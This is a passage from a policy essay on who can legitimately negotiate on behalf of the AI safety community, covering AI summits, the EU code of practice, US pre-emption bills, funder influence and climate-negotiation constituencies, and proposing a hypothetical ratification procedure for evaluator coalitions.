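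AIDS activists also had a claim to represent others that AI safety negotiators lack. Many of them had the disease, so their lives depended on what they negotiated, and officials could see whom they resembled and whom they didn't. A safety team that left a wider coalition would keep its expertise and contacts, as TAG did. But a bad agreement might harm people who had never heard of the team, and it might harm the team's members no more than anyone else.

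## Whether the other side may choose who speaks

When AIDS activists disagreed about saquinavir, the FDA could decide whose advice to act on. Governments and AI developers can choose among AI safety groups in the same way. When they invite a group to negotiate, they recognize it as the party to deal with. The group gains influence at once, even if none of its colleagues authorized it, because it can see proposals and ask for changes before anyone else knows about them.

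Employers have long known that they benefit from choosing who negotiates with them. Many American companies in the 1930s set up and paid for their own staff unions, until a 1935 law banned the practice. In Britain, the Pharmacists' Defence Association Union asked the chemist chain Boots for recognition in 2012. Boots instead signed an agreement with a different body, the Boots Pharmacists' Association. The agreement did not cover pay, but it blocked the union's application for statutory recognition. The pharmacists had to vote out the association in 2018 before they could vote in the union in 2019. AI safety researchers have no such procedure for replacing a group that a developer has chosen.

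### Why the choice can be reasonable

Suppose a developer discovers on a Friday that its new model can break into hospital computers, and officials need advice by Monday. The officials will call three people they know to be competent, and few researchers would want them to wait for the community to elect representatives. The three must also be able to keep a secret, because the details would help attackers. An open meeting would be slower and less safe, and most attendees might know little about hospital computers.

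An elected government can also argue that voters chose it to make decisions, so it may ask anyone for help, and that voters can remove it if the advice turns out badly. An AI safety group with no members can hardly claim a better right to pick the government's advisers. But this argument justifies only taking advice from the people the government chose, not treating their agreement as everyone's. Developers can't use it because nobody elected them, though they can say they are responsible for who sees their unreleased models.

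### How selection favours the accommodating

Officials can end up with accommodating advisers without meaning to. An official who can invite three people to a meeting will probably choose those whose earlier advice was easy to use. A researcher who proposed an amendment was more useful than one who said the whole bill was worthless, even if the second researcher was right. After several rounds of invitations, most of those invited will be people who propose amendments.

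Recognition can also soften a group, just as dependence on access can soften an evaluator. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a mild negotiating group was chosen for its mildness or became mild after it was recognized.

Neither effect is inevitable. A government may want critics present to make an event more credible, or to learn what they will attack. The British government invited some critics to its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

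### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government chose the guests and limited the subject to the risks of the most capable "frontier" models. The guests included representatives of 28 countries and the European Union, the main AI companies, academics and some civil society groups. The AI safety community benefited from this selection, since the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center all received places.

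Many other organisations were not invited. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and individual experts wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They complained that big technology companies dominated a closed event, while workers and communities already affected by AI had little part in it. They had no power to change the guest list or the declaration that governments signed on the first day.

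Some of the invited groups agreed with them. A group of attendees asked governments to address both future harms and existing ones such as discrimination, in a statement published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They wanted laws requiring independent testing on terms set by regulators and researchers, arguing that companies should not "mark their own homework". The signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks.

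The attendees also wrote that the government had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, and that their own views were those "of a limited few". This is a good way to handle recognition from the other side. They used their access and told the audience how little being invited showed about anyone else's opinion.

A similar choice went against AI safety groups fifteen months later, when France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The guest list was much larger, and the agenda gave more room to jobs, investment and public services. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the summit paid too little attention to the risks of advanced AI and called it a "missed opportunity", the same phrase the excluded groups had used about Bletchley. Each host had invited the people who suited its agenda. If the AI safety field welcomes this when its own members are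 invited, it can't easily object when the next host prefers other people.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union tried to combine an open call for participants with selected drafters when it produced the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code gives companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, a voluntary way to show that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office invited anyone with relevant expertise or an interest in the subject to apply to take part, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first full meeting in September 2024.

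The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, who led four working groups and produced three drafts of the code before the final version. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risks, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce them. Marietje Schaake, who had signed the attendees' statement at Bletchley, chaired the group on how companies should manage risk internally. Participants didn't write the code, but they could submit written comments on each draft and question the chairs at online meetings.

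Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The Commission could justify this because the providers were the ones who would have to follow the code and knew most about what was practical. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave providers privileged access. A company can explain an objection better in an afternoon than someone can in two minutes at a meeting of hundreds.

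The main dispute was over which risks companies would have to assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, but the third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process that month because it thought the draft neglected the public's access to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested. The final code, published in July 2025, requires every signatory whose models pose systemic risk to assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

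This result suits much of the AI safety community, which can point to Bengio's role and the inclusion of loss of control. It suits human rights groups less. The separate workshops may explain part of the difference, but so may the AI Act's definition of systemic risk or the chairs' judgment. The providers didn't get everything they wanted either, since Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

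### The developers' joint safety talks

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called on companies to slow down, Chris Lehane of OpenAI revealed that his company had spent several weeks working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He compared this to airlines helping each other prevent accidents, according to NDTV Profit. He did not mention any independent safety group taking part.

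Mowshowitz reports that Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia opposed a planned group, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that would set standards for AI. Because the three developers leading the group had chosen one another and other companies objected, they couldn't claim to speak for the AI industry, let alone for the researchers who check its work.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, including its restrictions on agreements between competitors. He said that he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for an exemption that let AI companies coordinate on safety. He thought the companies wanted to keep new competitors out, and said that it "sure sounds like moat digging." Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an exemption, but two senators had proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats,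 and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. A test that costs $10 million per model would barely affect OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business, so a large company may support the test for reasons other than safety. But the test might still be needed. One way to find out is to ask people who would gain nothing from keeping start-ups out, but apparently no such people took part in the developers' talks.

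The day after Lehane spoke, a coalition sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). It asked for binding safety standards from "the government, not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, Encode AI, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, along with Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. The letter showed senators that the three companies did not speak for a large part of the AI safety field on who should write the standards.

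### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, President Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

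The accord is one page long and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Under it, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The accord does not specify who picks the auditor, so in practice the company chooses, as with the embedded evaluators.

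Two weeks after Ferguson warned against coordination, recognition by the White House gave the six companies political cover for some of it. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Mowshowitz thinks this comes close to an exemption from antitrust law. Regulators could still sue in theory, but they would be suing companies for holding meetings that the president had approved.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Trump had invited him to a private dinner a few days before the signing, and Amodei had also met John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Trump then told reporters that Amodei "agrees with everyone. I mean, we all agree." When a CNN reporter tried to ask Amodei whether the accord would be enough, Trump cut her off.

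This suggests that Trump treated a company chief as the voice of caution and presented his signature as settling an argument. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the seating plan put Amodei well away from Trump, with Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg closer. Amodei also didn't claim to represent anyone except Anthropic, and he told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

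Amodei may sincerely believe most of what independent safety groups believe, but he runs a company that has to compete with the other five. The groups that wrote to the Senate asked for binding standards and mandatory audits. The accord contains voluntary versions of both and says only that "it may make sense" to turn them into law over time. If one of those groups had taken part in the negotiations, it could have refused to sign, and reporters would have asked why.

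Trump said he was considering a ten-person committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name anyone. Whoever chose the members would again be deciding who speaks for people who favor caution.

### Trading away state laws

In the federal talks on AI legislation, the negotiators could give up state laws that others had won. Congress can pre-empt state laws, either by replacing them with a federal rule or by forbidding states to legislate on a subject at all. The technology industry wants pre-emption because it would prefer one set of rules to fifty. AI safety groups want federal rules too, but many of them helped pass the state laws that a federal bill might remove, such as California's SB 53.

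A federal law can work as a ceiling or as a floor. Suppose California requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, Texas requires nothing, and Congress decides on 30 days. Under a ceiling, companies have 30 days everywhere. Under a floor, they have 15 days in California and 30 in Texas. A negotiator in Washington who accepts a ceiling gains a rule for Texas but gives up a stricter one in California that legislators and campaigners there may have spent years on.

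In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The next serious attempt to limit state AI laws was the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that appeared on 4 June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but left them free to regulate how people use AI.

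Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office argued that the federal government could handle rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers better, and that state attorneys general would still enforce them. The draft also included fines of up to $1 million a day.

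Company chiefs had easy access to the people who would decide. Semafor reported that Sam Altman met the leaders of both parties in the House and the Democratic leader in the Senate the day before the draft appeared. By then OpenAI was asking Congress to build on the stronger state laws, including one in Illinois that Anthropic also supported. Trahan said she wanted Congress to act because otherwise a couple of powerful companies would set the rules.

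#### What the safety groups said

AI safety groups began objecting before the draft came out. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) organised a letter against pre-emption in May, which Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute signed alongside the American Federation of Teachers and Greenpeace USA. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Its president, Brad Carson, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling.

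The groups differed over how much of the draft to condemn. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but wanted states to keep the lead. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project strongly opposed it (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected, signing a letter that warned companies would use the three-year freeze to get state laws struck down in court (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

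The sponsors then revised the safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It keeps state rules that protect children. Four organisations spoke publicly about the changes:

| Organisation | What it said about the revision |
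|---|---|
| AVERI, which works on auditing AI | Strongest AI safety proposal so far, after substantial engagement; still wants improvements |
| Encode AI | "Meaningfully better" than the draft; important issues remain |
| Public Knowledge, a consumer group | Supports the bill, after the sponsors addressed its criticisms |
| Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI | Welcomes changes "from across the field"; wants the government able to act earlier |

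Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press material, includes the statements from AVERI and Encode and Trahan's account of working with Public Knowledge. Fathom published its own statement. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the bill, also thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates for improving it.

This is fairly good evidence that some safety groups influenced the text, but it comes from people with reasons to be polite, since sponsors like to show that they listened and groups like to show that they had influence. The bill is also built around the kind of outside checking that AVERI and Fathom recommend, as it would license organisations to verify developers' safety work. They may be right about verification, but their approval is little evidence of what groups that cared more about state laws thought.

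ARI objected instead that the Trahan–Obernolte bill left developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation). It gave the sponsors credit for letting the government halt a release. A group that thinks verification matters most could accept this arrangement, but one that thinks the government should decide in advance could not.

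Encode had a better claim than most groups to bargain over SB 53 because it had sponsored the law. But others had helped win it, and groups in New York and Illinois had their own state laws to lose. In a September letter to the Senate, Encode, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI agreed that Congress should set a minimum standard and not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

These groups don't reject every federal deal. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists all three as supporters of her bill, which was meant to turn the White House's proposals for a national AI policy into law. An official could have cited a document to claim either that AI safety groups favoured national rules or that they opposed them.

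#### A trade with someone else's allies

In June, Blackburn was also reportedly leading talks on a different deal. Republicans would get limits on state AI laws, and supporters of children's online safety would get federal bills they had wanted for years, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Several White House offices met child safety groups to discuss those bills, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

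If the deal had given up SB 53, a child safety group would have traded away a law that mattered more to others, much as Common Sense Media had traded away parents' right to sue. But Blackburn's office said that the package would displace only state laws on the subjects it covered, so the people most likely to lose out were campaigners in states with strong child safety laws. Whoever proposes a trade like this can look for the group that cares least about what would be given up.

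After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

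With a federal floor, someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. For example, a state might require reports within 15 days on five kinds of incident, while the federal law allows 30 days but covers ten kinds. The two sides also still strongly disagreed on the principle. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group asked for one consistent national standard, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

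The table compares the five processes by who controlled entry and what the people outside could do.

| Process | Who chose the participants | Who was left out | What outsiders could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | British government | Most trade unions and civil society groups | Nothing in the declaration; they could criticise it |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Open applications; AI Office appointed the chairs | Non-providers, from the providers' workshops | Drafts, through written comments |
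| Developers' safety talks, 2026 | The three companies | Other developers; apparently all independent groups | Nothing directly; regulators could object |
| White House Accord, 2026 | White House | Independent safety groups | Nothing in the text; Congress could pass a law |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | The bill's sponsors | State lawmakers had no vote | The text, through public comment, lobbying and elections |

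### Whether open consultation solves the problem

If selection is the problem, governments could let everyone comment. *Lost in Translation*, by Aaronson and Moreno (2025), examined three attempts to do this. The United States asked for comments on the risks of AI models that anyone can download, Colombia on a plan for adopting AI ethically, and Australia on how to support responsible AI. Aaronson and Moreno classified the commenters and looked for evidence that each government had sought a wide range of views, given people enough information and used their comments.

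Few people took part. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Individuals sent about 74% of the American comments and 36% of the published Australian ones, while academics supplied more than half of Colombia's. The American notice contained 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

Colombia gave the public just over a week to comment on its draft plan. It released the final plan six days after comments closed, kept the draft's structure and content, and did not say what the comments had changed. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used them. The American report also did not show how comments had affected it.

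Australia did more. It kept the consultation open for two months, held a virtual town hall for 345 people, ran 11 smaller roundtables, and published a response that linked concerns to planned measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers. The government did not say who had attended the events.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, since they connect the advisory group to what people had asked for. Some of their Australian figures differ between the tables and the text, though not by enough to affect the comparison. They also fault the governments because less than 1% of the population replied, but 1% of Americans would be more than 3 million people, and no agency could read that many comments with care.

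The study is more convincing on what happens after the comments arrive. Officials who accept comments from anyone still choose which ones to act on. If they don't explain the choice, a critic can't tell whether they rejected an argument or never read it. An AI safety group with a friend in the ministry can find out, so an open consultation may barely reduce the advantage of favoured groups.

### What would show that selection changed an outcome

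None of these cases proves that different participants would have produced a different result. The Bletchley and Paris summits had different guests and different outcomes, but their hosts also wanted different things, so each might have reached the same result with the other's guests. Trahan's move to a floor followed both months of objections from safety groups and an election that made Republican votes less necessary.

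Dated drafts would provide better evidence. If the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published every request for changes and the date of every meeting, researchers could compare requests for the same amendment from groups that had meetings and groups that only wrote in. If requests succeeded much more often with a meeting, access would be the likely reason, provided the two sets of groups were about equally expert and well connected. The EU's drafts allow a similar comparison between providers' requests in their workshops and others' written requests, if the AI Office releases full records of both.

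To find out whether developers prefer evaluators who are accommodating, researchers would need to know what minimum terms the evaluators had set before any of them were invited. Suppose ten groups each published the least access they would accept, and a developer then chose three. If those three had asked for the least and were no more skilled than the rest, the developer probably chose them because they were easy to deal with. If they had asked for as much as the others and lowered their demands only after the invitation, recognition probably made them more accommodating.

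A legislative committee could run the cleanest test. If it regularly hears four witnesses on AI, it could draw two by lottery from a list of qualified applicants and choose the other two as usual. After a few dozen hearings, it could compare how often each kind of witness supported the bill as written and how often their proposed amendments became law.

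## How negotiators can be held to account

People who did not choose the negotiators may still be able to hold them to account for what they sign. A donor can stop funding their employer, colleagues can refuse to work with them, and a developer can sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. None of this requires a membership organization, but the people who can impose these penalties are often not the people whose support the negotiators offer in exchange for concessions.

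World politics has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because no global electorate can vote powerful organisations out. Grant and Keohane (2005) argue in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that accountability can still exist there. They define it as some people having the right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they met it and impose a penalty if they didn't.

The right to hold a negotiator to account can rest on delegation, which gives it to those who granted the negotiator power, or on participation, which gives it to those whom that power affects. World Bank officials answer to the governments that created the Bank, and think that the campaigners who criticise them answer to nobody. The campaigners complain that the Bank doesn't answer to the poor people its policies affect. An AI evaluator could have the same argument with its critics. It would say that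 it answers to its board and donors, while other evaluators would object that they now have to accept a contract clause it negotiated.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability, which always comes after an act, from checks, which can prevent it. An American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. The AI safety community has few checks on its negotiators, since an evaluator and a developer can sign a contract without anyone else's approval. It therefore depends more on penalties afterwards.

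### Who can impose a penalty

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, leaving out elections because global institutions don't hold them. The table applies these mechanisms to someone who negotiates with a developer on behalf of an AI safety non-profit.

| Mechanism | Who could use it | Penalty for the negotiator or their organisation | Limits in AI safety |
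|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The negotiator's employer | Loss of a job or promotion | The employer may have gained from the deal |
| Supervisory | A body with authority over the organisation | Narrower powers, or removal of its head | The field has no such body |
| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller grant, or none | Only a few people hold this power |
| Legal | Courts, if a developer or regulator brings a case | Damages or a court order | Covers broken contracts and fraud, but rarely a bad bargain |
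| Market | Donors and customers who can go elsewhere | Lost donations and contracts | They may not know what the negotiator conceded |
| Peer | Other safety organisations | Lost cooperation | They may need the negotiator's help |
| Public reputation | Officials, journalists and the public | Lost credibility and invitations | Few of them follow the details |

Most of these mechanisms can apply to an AI safety negotiator, but only employers, funders and developers can impose the heaviest penalties. Researchers elsewhere in the field can only withdraw their cooperation or criticise the negotiator in public, and they need to know what happened to do either.

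Greenpeace's dispute with Shell shows how peers can correct an unelected organisation. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil installation Shell planned to dump in the North Sea contained 5,000 tons of oil. It later admitted that this was a large overestimate, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. That body could examine the evidence about the oil, but nobody outside the talks can check a negotiator's claim that a developer would never have offered better terms.

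Grant and Keohane think such mechanisms constrain non-governmental organisations well while those organisations are weak, and less well once they are credible enough to survive their mistakes. The same probably applies in AI safety, where colleagues would have less power to punish the more influential negotiators. A new evaluator that signs a bad agreement may find that nobody wants to work with it, but legislators and developers would go on consulting a famous one.

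### Funders as hidden principals

Most non-profits start because an activist decides to start one, so no constituency delegates power to them. Grant and Keohane allow one limited exception, when a small number of donors watch an organisation closely and may be delegating power to it through their money. Those donors would then be principals, even if nobody mentions them when the organisation negotiates with a developer.

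Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, writes that Coefficient Giving gives substantially more to AI safety than any other funder, and at least ten times more in almost all cases. He names other funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but thinks it matters more whether any of them could replace Coefficient Giving if it left. Often none could, so one grant officer's decision can practically determine whether an organisation survives.

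Nobody has published a reliable figure for Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety funding. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animals. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with chief executive Alexander Berger, reports that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

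Asked whether organisations such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, Berger said that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist". Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Redwood was later one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Coefficient Giving could affect the investigation without interfering in it, because it had helped determine years earlier which groups would be available.

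Coefficient Giving has also acknowledged that it can't fund everyone deserving. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it told other donors that its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, was not well placed to support some areas and organisations. An organisation in one of those areas may have a good case but lack the staff to take part in negotiations.

Neither Lewars nor Smith reports that Coefficient Giving has told a grantee what to accept from a developer. But grantees can anticipate what a funder wants. Lewars says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He advises donors on several causes and doesn't say whether these were AI safety organisations. He also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory firm and a fund that could benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

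Having more funders would not necessarily make negotiators more accountable. Lewars himself raises the objection that, if ten funders can each act alone, the people behind a harmful project need to convince only the most optimistic one. A group that wanted to accept terrible terms could look for a willing funder in the same way. A single large funder could refuse to pay for the work, and it has the staff and knowledge to judge a complicated agreement. It may therefore be better at holding negotiators to account than anyone else in the field, although it would do so for its own purposes and not for the colleagues whose credibility is at stake.

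The funders' interests may also change. Smith expected Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for donations after Anthropic and OpenAI go public. He cited an estimate that the share sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger estimated that donations would reach around $40 billion a year if donors spent a tenth of those assets annually. He denied that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation", but TNW, a technology news site, argued that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

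A negotiator should disclose who its main donors are and whether they own part of the company it is negotiating with. This would matter most for a group that negotiates with Anthropic while relying on donations from Anthropic's shareholders. Donors who still hold shares, unlike those who have sold them, might lose a lot of money if the group's report delays a model, and the group would know this.

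### How climate groups choose their spokespeople

Thousands of organisations that often disagree have needed spokespeople at the UN climate negotiations. Governments negotiating under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) admit non-governmental organisations as observers, and had admitted more than 2,900 by December 2021, according to UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies* (2022). Most belong to one of nine constituencies: business, the environment, local government, indigenous peoples, research, trade unions, women and gender, youth, and farmers.

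Each constituency has one or more "focal points", who deal with the treaty's secretariat on its behalf, and sets its own rules for choosing them. A single network dominates some constituencies. *Institutional Accountability of Non-state Actors in the UNFCCC* (Kuyper, Bäckstrand and Schroeder) reports that the Climate Action Network (CAN) allocated the environmental groups' focal point. *Accountability and Representation* (Kuyper and Bäckstrand, 2016) found that how members hold focal points to account varies with whether their constituency has a parallel body outside the UN talks. Groups that already have their own rules and meetings presumably use them in the talks too.

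Focal points pass on information, hold daily meetings during conferences and propose names for the speakers' list. When a workshop has few places, the secretariat asks them to nominate people with the right expertise (UNFCCC). Speakers may use the constituency's name. In June 2026, Ann Harrison told negotiators "I speak on behalf of ENGO" (environmental non-governmental organisations) in a statement for the two main environmental networks (Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice, *SB64 Intervention*, 2026).

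A UNFCCC focal point can't commit anyone to much. Organisations join a constituency voluntarily, can still contact the secretariat directly, and aren't bound by what the focal point says. Under the official guidance, a focal point has no "sovereignty" over the group. Only governments can propose topics for negotiation (UNFCCC), and they may keep informal meetings closed. A constituency can't file a written submission itself, so a member has to file it on the others' behalf. The research constituency gives its focal point no mandate to advocate policies.

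These limits help explain why the system can work with such loose authorization. A bad statement by a focal point may embarrass the other members, but they keep their access and their right to publish. An AI safety team that trades an endorsement for access would need clearer permission.

#### What the members complain about

Even speaking in a group's name is a problem when most of its members belong to no network. At the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, 598 of 732 environmental organisations (82%) belonged to neither of the two networks that represent them, Climate Action Network (CAN) and Demand Climate Justice (UNFCCC). Unless that share has changed a great deal, statements made "on behalf of ENGO", the environmental NGO group, cover many organisations outside both networks. About 73% of the observers at the conference came from the UN's "Western Europe and others" group of countries.

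The secretariat reviewed the arrangements after the Glasgow conference. Many observers felt shut out, and UNFCCC acknowledged in its report on the review that organisations with more resources could dominate. The number of registered observers rose from 10,270 in Glasgow to more than 17,500 two years later, so there was less speaking time and fewer meeting rooms for each. Some observers complained that too much went through the constituencies, according to UNFCCC's *Observer Organizations*.

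Members unhappy with a focal point can demand an explanation at the daily meetings, but Kuyper and colleagues found few formal ways to punish a focal point who does the job poorly. Some youth members instead created working groups that could approach the secretariat without the focal point's help. One youth focal point said this made it harder to form a common position, which is partly why it was a penalty.

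Environmental activists went further in 2007. They thought CAN put too much effort into lobbying and objected to its support for emissions trading, so they launched a rival network, Climate Justice Now!, and left the constituency to CAN. Kuyper and colleagues call this a complete exit, and note that CAN's members later tried to repair the split. An undated list of the constituencies' contacts gives one for members of CAN, another for members of Climate Justice Now!, and a third, at the secretariat, for groups in neither (UNFCCC). The third contact is worth copying because people outside every faction also need somewhere to send an objection.

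The climate system benefits from a list of admitted organisations, which the AI safety community lacks. But governments control that list, so the negotiating parties in effect decide who counts as an observer. The Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice complains that polluting interests have gained influence this way, and wants governments to consider whom the observers represent. The equivalent in AI safety would be developers or officials controlling the membership list.

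### An illustrative procedure for 40 organisations

AI safety groups could avoid this by drawing up a roll for a single negotiation. The procedure below is a hypothetical example with invented numbers.

Suppose 40 organisations that test or study AI models want access to a developer's models before release. They sign a common set of rules, close the list of signatories, give each organisation one vote and elect five negotiators.

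| Step | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Two public pages state what the five may request, what they may offer and what they may not offer | Three weeks of drafting; less room for unexpected trades |
| Disclosure | Candidates list their employer's main funders, and their own shares, recent jobs and job applications | Less privacy and fewer candidates |
| Reports | The five report every second Friday, even if nothing has happened | Staff time and leaks |
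| Ratification | At least 27 of the 40 must vote yes within ten days | Delay; any 14 can block a deal |
| Minority statement | Opponents publish their reasons on the same page as the deal | A less impressive endorsement |
| Recall | Any ten can call a vote, and 21 can remove a negotiator | Negotiators may avoid useful but unpopular compromises |
| Expiry | The mandate ends after six months, and any endorsement after a year | More frequent negotiations |

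In Grant and Keohane's terms, ratification is a check, because it can stop a deal, while recall is a form of accountability, because it punishes the negotiators afterwards. The coalition needs both. If it could only vote on the final text, it would have no remedy against a team that quietly dropped the main demand and left it to choose between a poor deal and none. Recall alone would let it dismiss the team only after the team had given away the coalition's endorsement.

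The mandate in this example allows the five to offer a joint statement that the access terms are acceptable, provided they get at least 20 working days with each model and the right to publish. They may not offer support for a bill, praise for the developer's whole safety plan or anyone's silence. Publishing the minimum lets the developer know that it can offer just 20 days, but 40 organisations would struggle to keep the number secret. They should therefore publish only a minimum below which they would walk away, and let the five keep their higher target private.

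Candidates for negotiator should disclose conflicts of interest before the election. Some child safety groups left a coalition after learning that OpenAI was paying for it. If they had known at the start, they might have calmly accepted or refused the arrangement. A candidate who has applied for a job at the developer doesn't have to withdraw. The 40 voters may decide that her knowledge of the company is worth the risk, but they should know about the application when they vote.

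Ratification requires votes in favour from two thirds of the coalition's 40 organisations, which means at least 27. Organisations that don't vote count as opposed. If the rule required only two thirds of the votes cast, and 30 organisations voted, 20 could approve a deal for the whole coalition.

### A deal with 27 in favour and 13 against

After two months, the developer offers 25 working days with each new model. Evaluators may publish after 45 days, with redactions for security. Each evaluator must have a secure office and background checks, which would cost about $200,000 a year. The organisations approve the deal by 27 votes to 13. Eight of the opponents can't afford the office, and the other five think the joint statement will make the developer look more careful than it is.

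The deal passes with the support of 67.5% of the 40 organisations. The negotiators can tell a legislative committee that 27 organisations in their coalition approved these access terms and 13 voted against them. They may also say that the coalition approved the deal, because all 40 agreed to the voting rule beforehand. They should link to the minority statement whenever they publish the result, and the agreement should require the developer to do the same.

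The negotiators can't claim that 40 organisations or the AI safety community support the deal, or that anyone in the coalition has found the developer's models safe. Nor can they speak for the organisations' employees, because a director may have voted on behalf of 50 staff without asking any of them.

The 13 keep nearly all of their freedom. They can criticise the terms, decline the access and negotiate with the developer themselves, which workers outvoted in an American union ballot cannot do. The contract binds only the organisations that sign it. But the 13 would be wrong to say that the five had no authority to conclude it, because the 13 took part in granting that authority.

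The disclosures help others interpret the result. Suppose that 30 of the organisations have the same main funder:

| Main funder | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The same large funder (30 organisations) | 24 | 6 |
| Other funders (10 organisations) | 3 | 7 |
| All 40 | 27 | 13 |

80% of the first funder's grantees support the deal, but only 30% of the other organisations do. The funder may have influenced the vote, or it may have chosen groups that already thought alike. An official who knows the breakdown has reason to doubt that the 27 supporters reached their conclusions independently. The coalition could require a majority in each group, in which case this deal would fail. But that rule would also let five of the ten organisations with other funders block something that the remaining 35 wanted.

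Better reporting might have produced a better deal. If the eight small organisations had learned about the secure office a month earlier, the five could have asked the developer to provide a shared secure room on its premises. If that had satisfied all eight, the vote would have been 35 to 5.

### What the procedure costs

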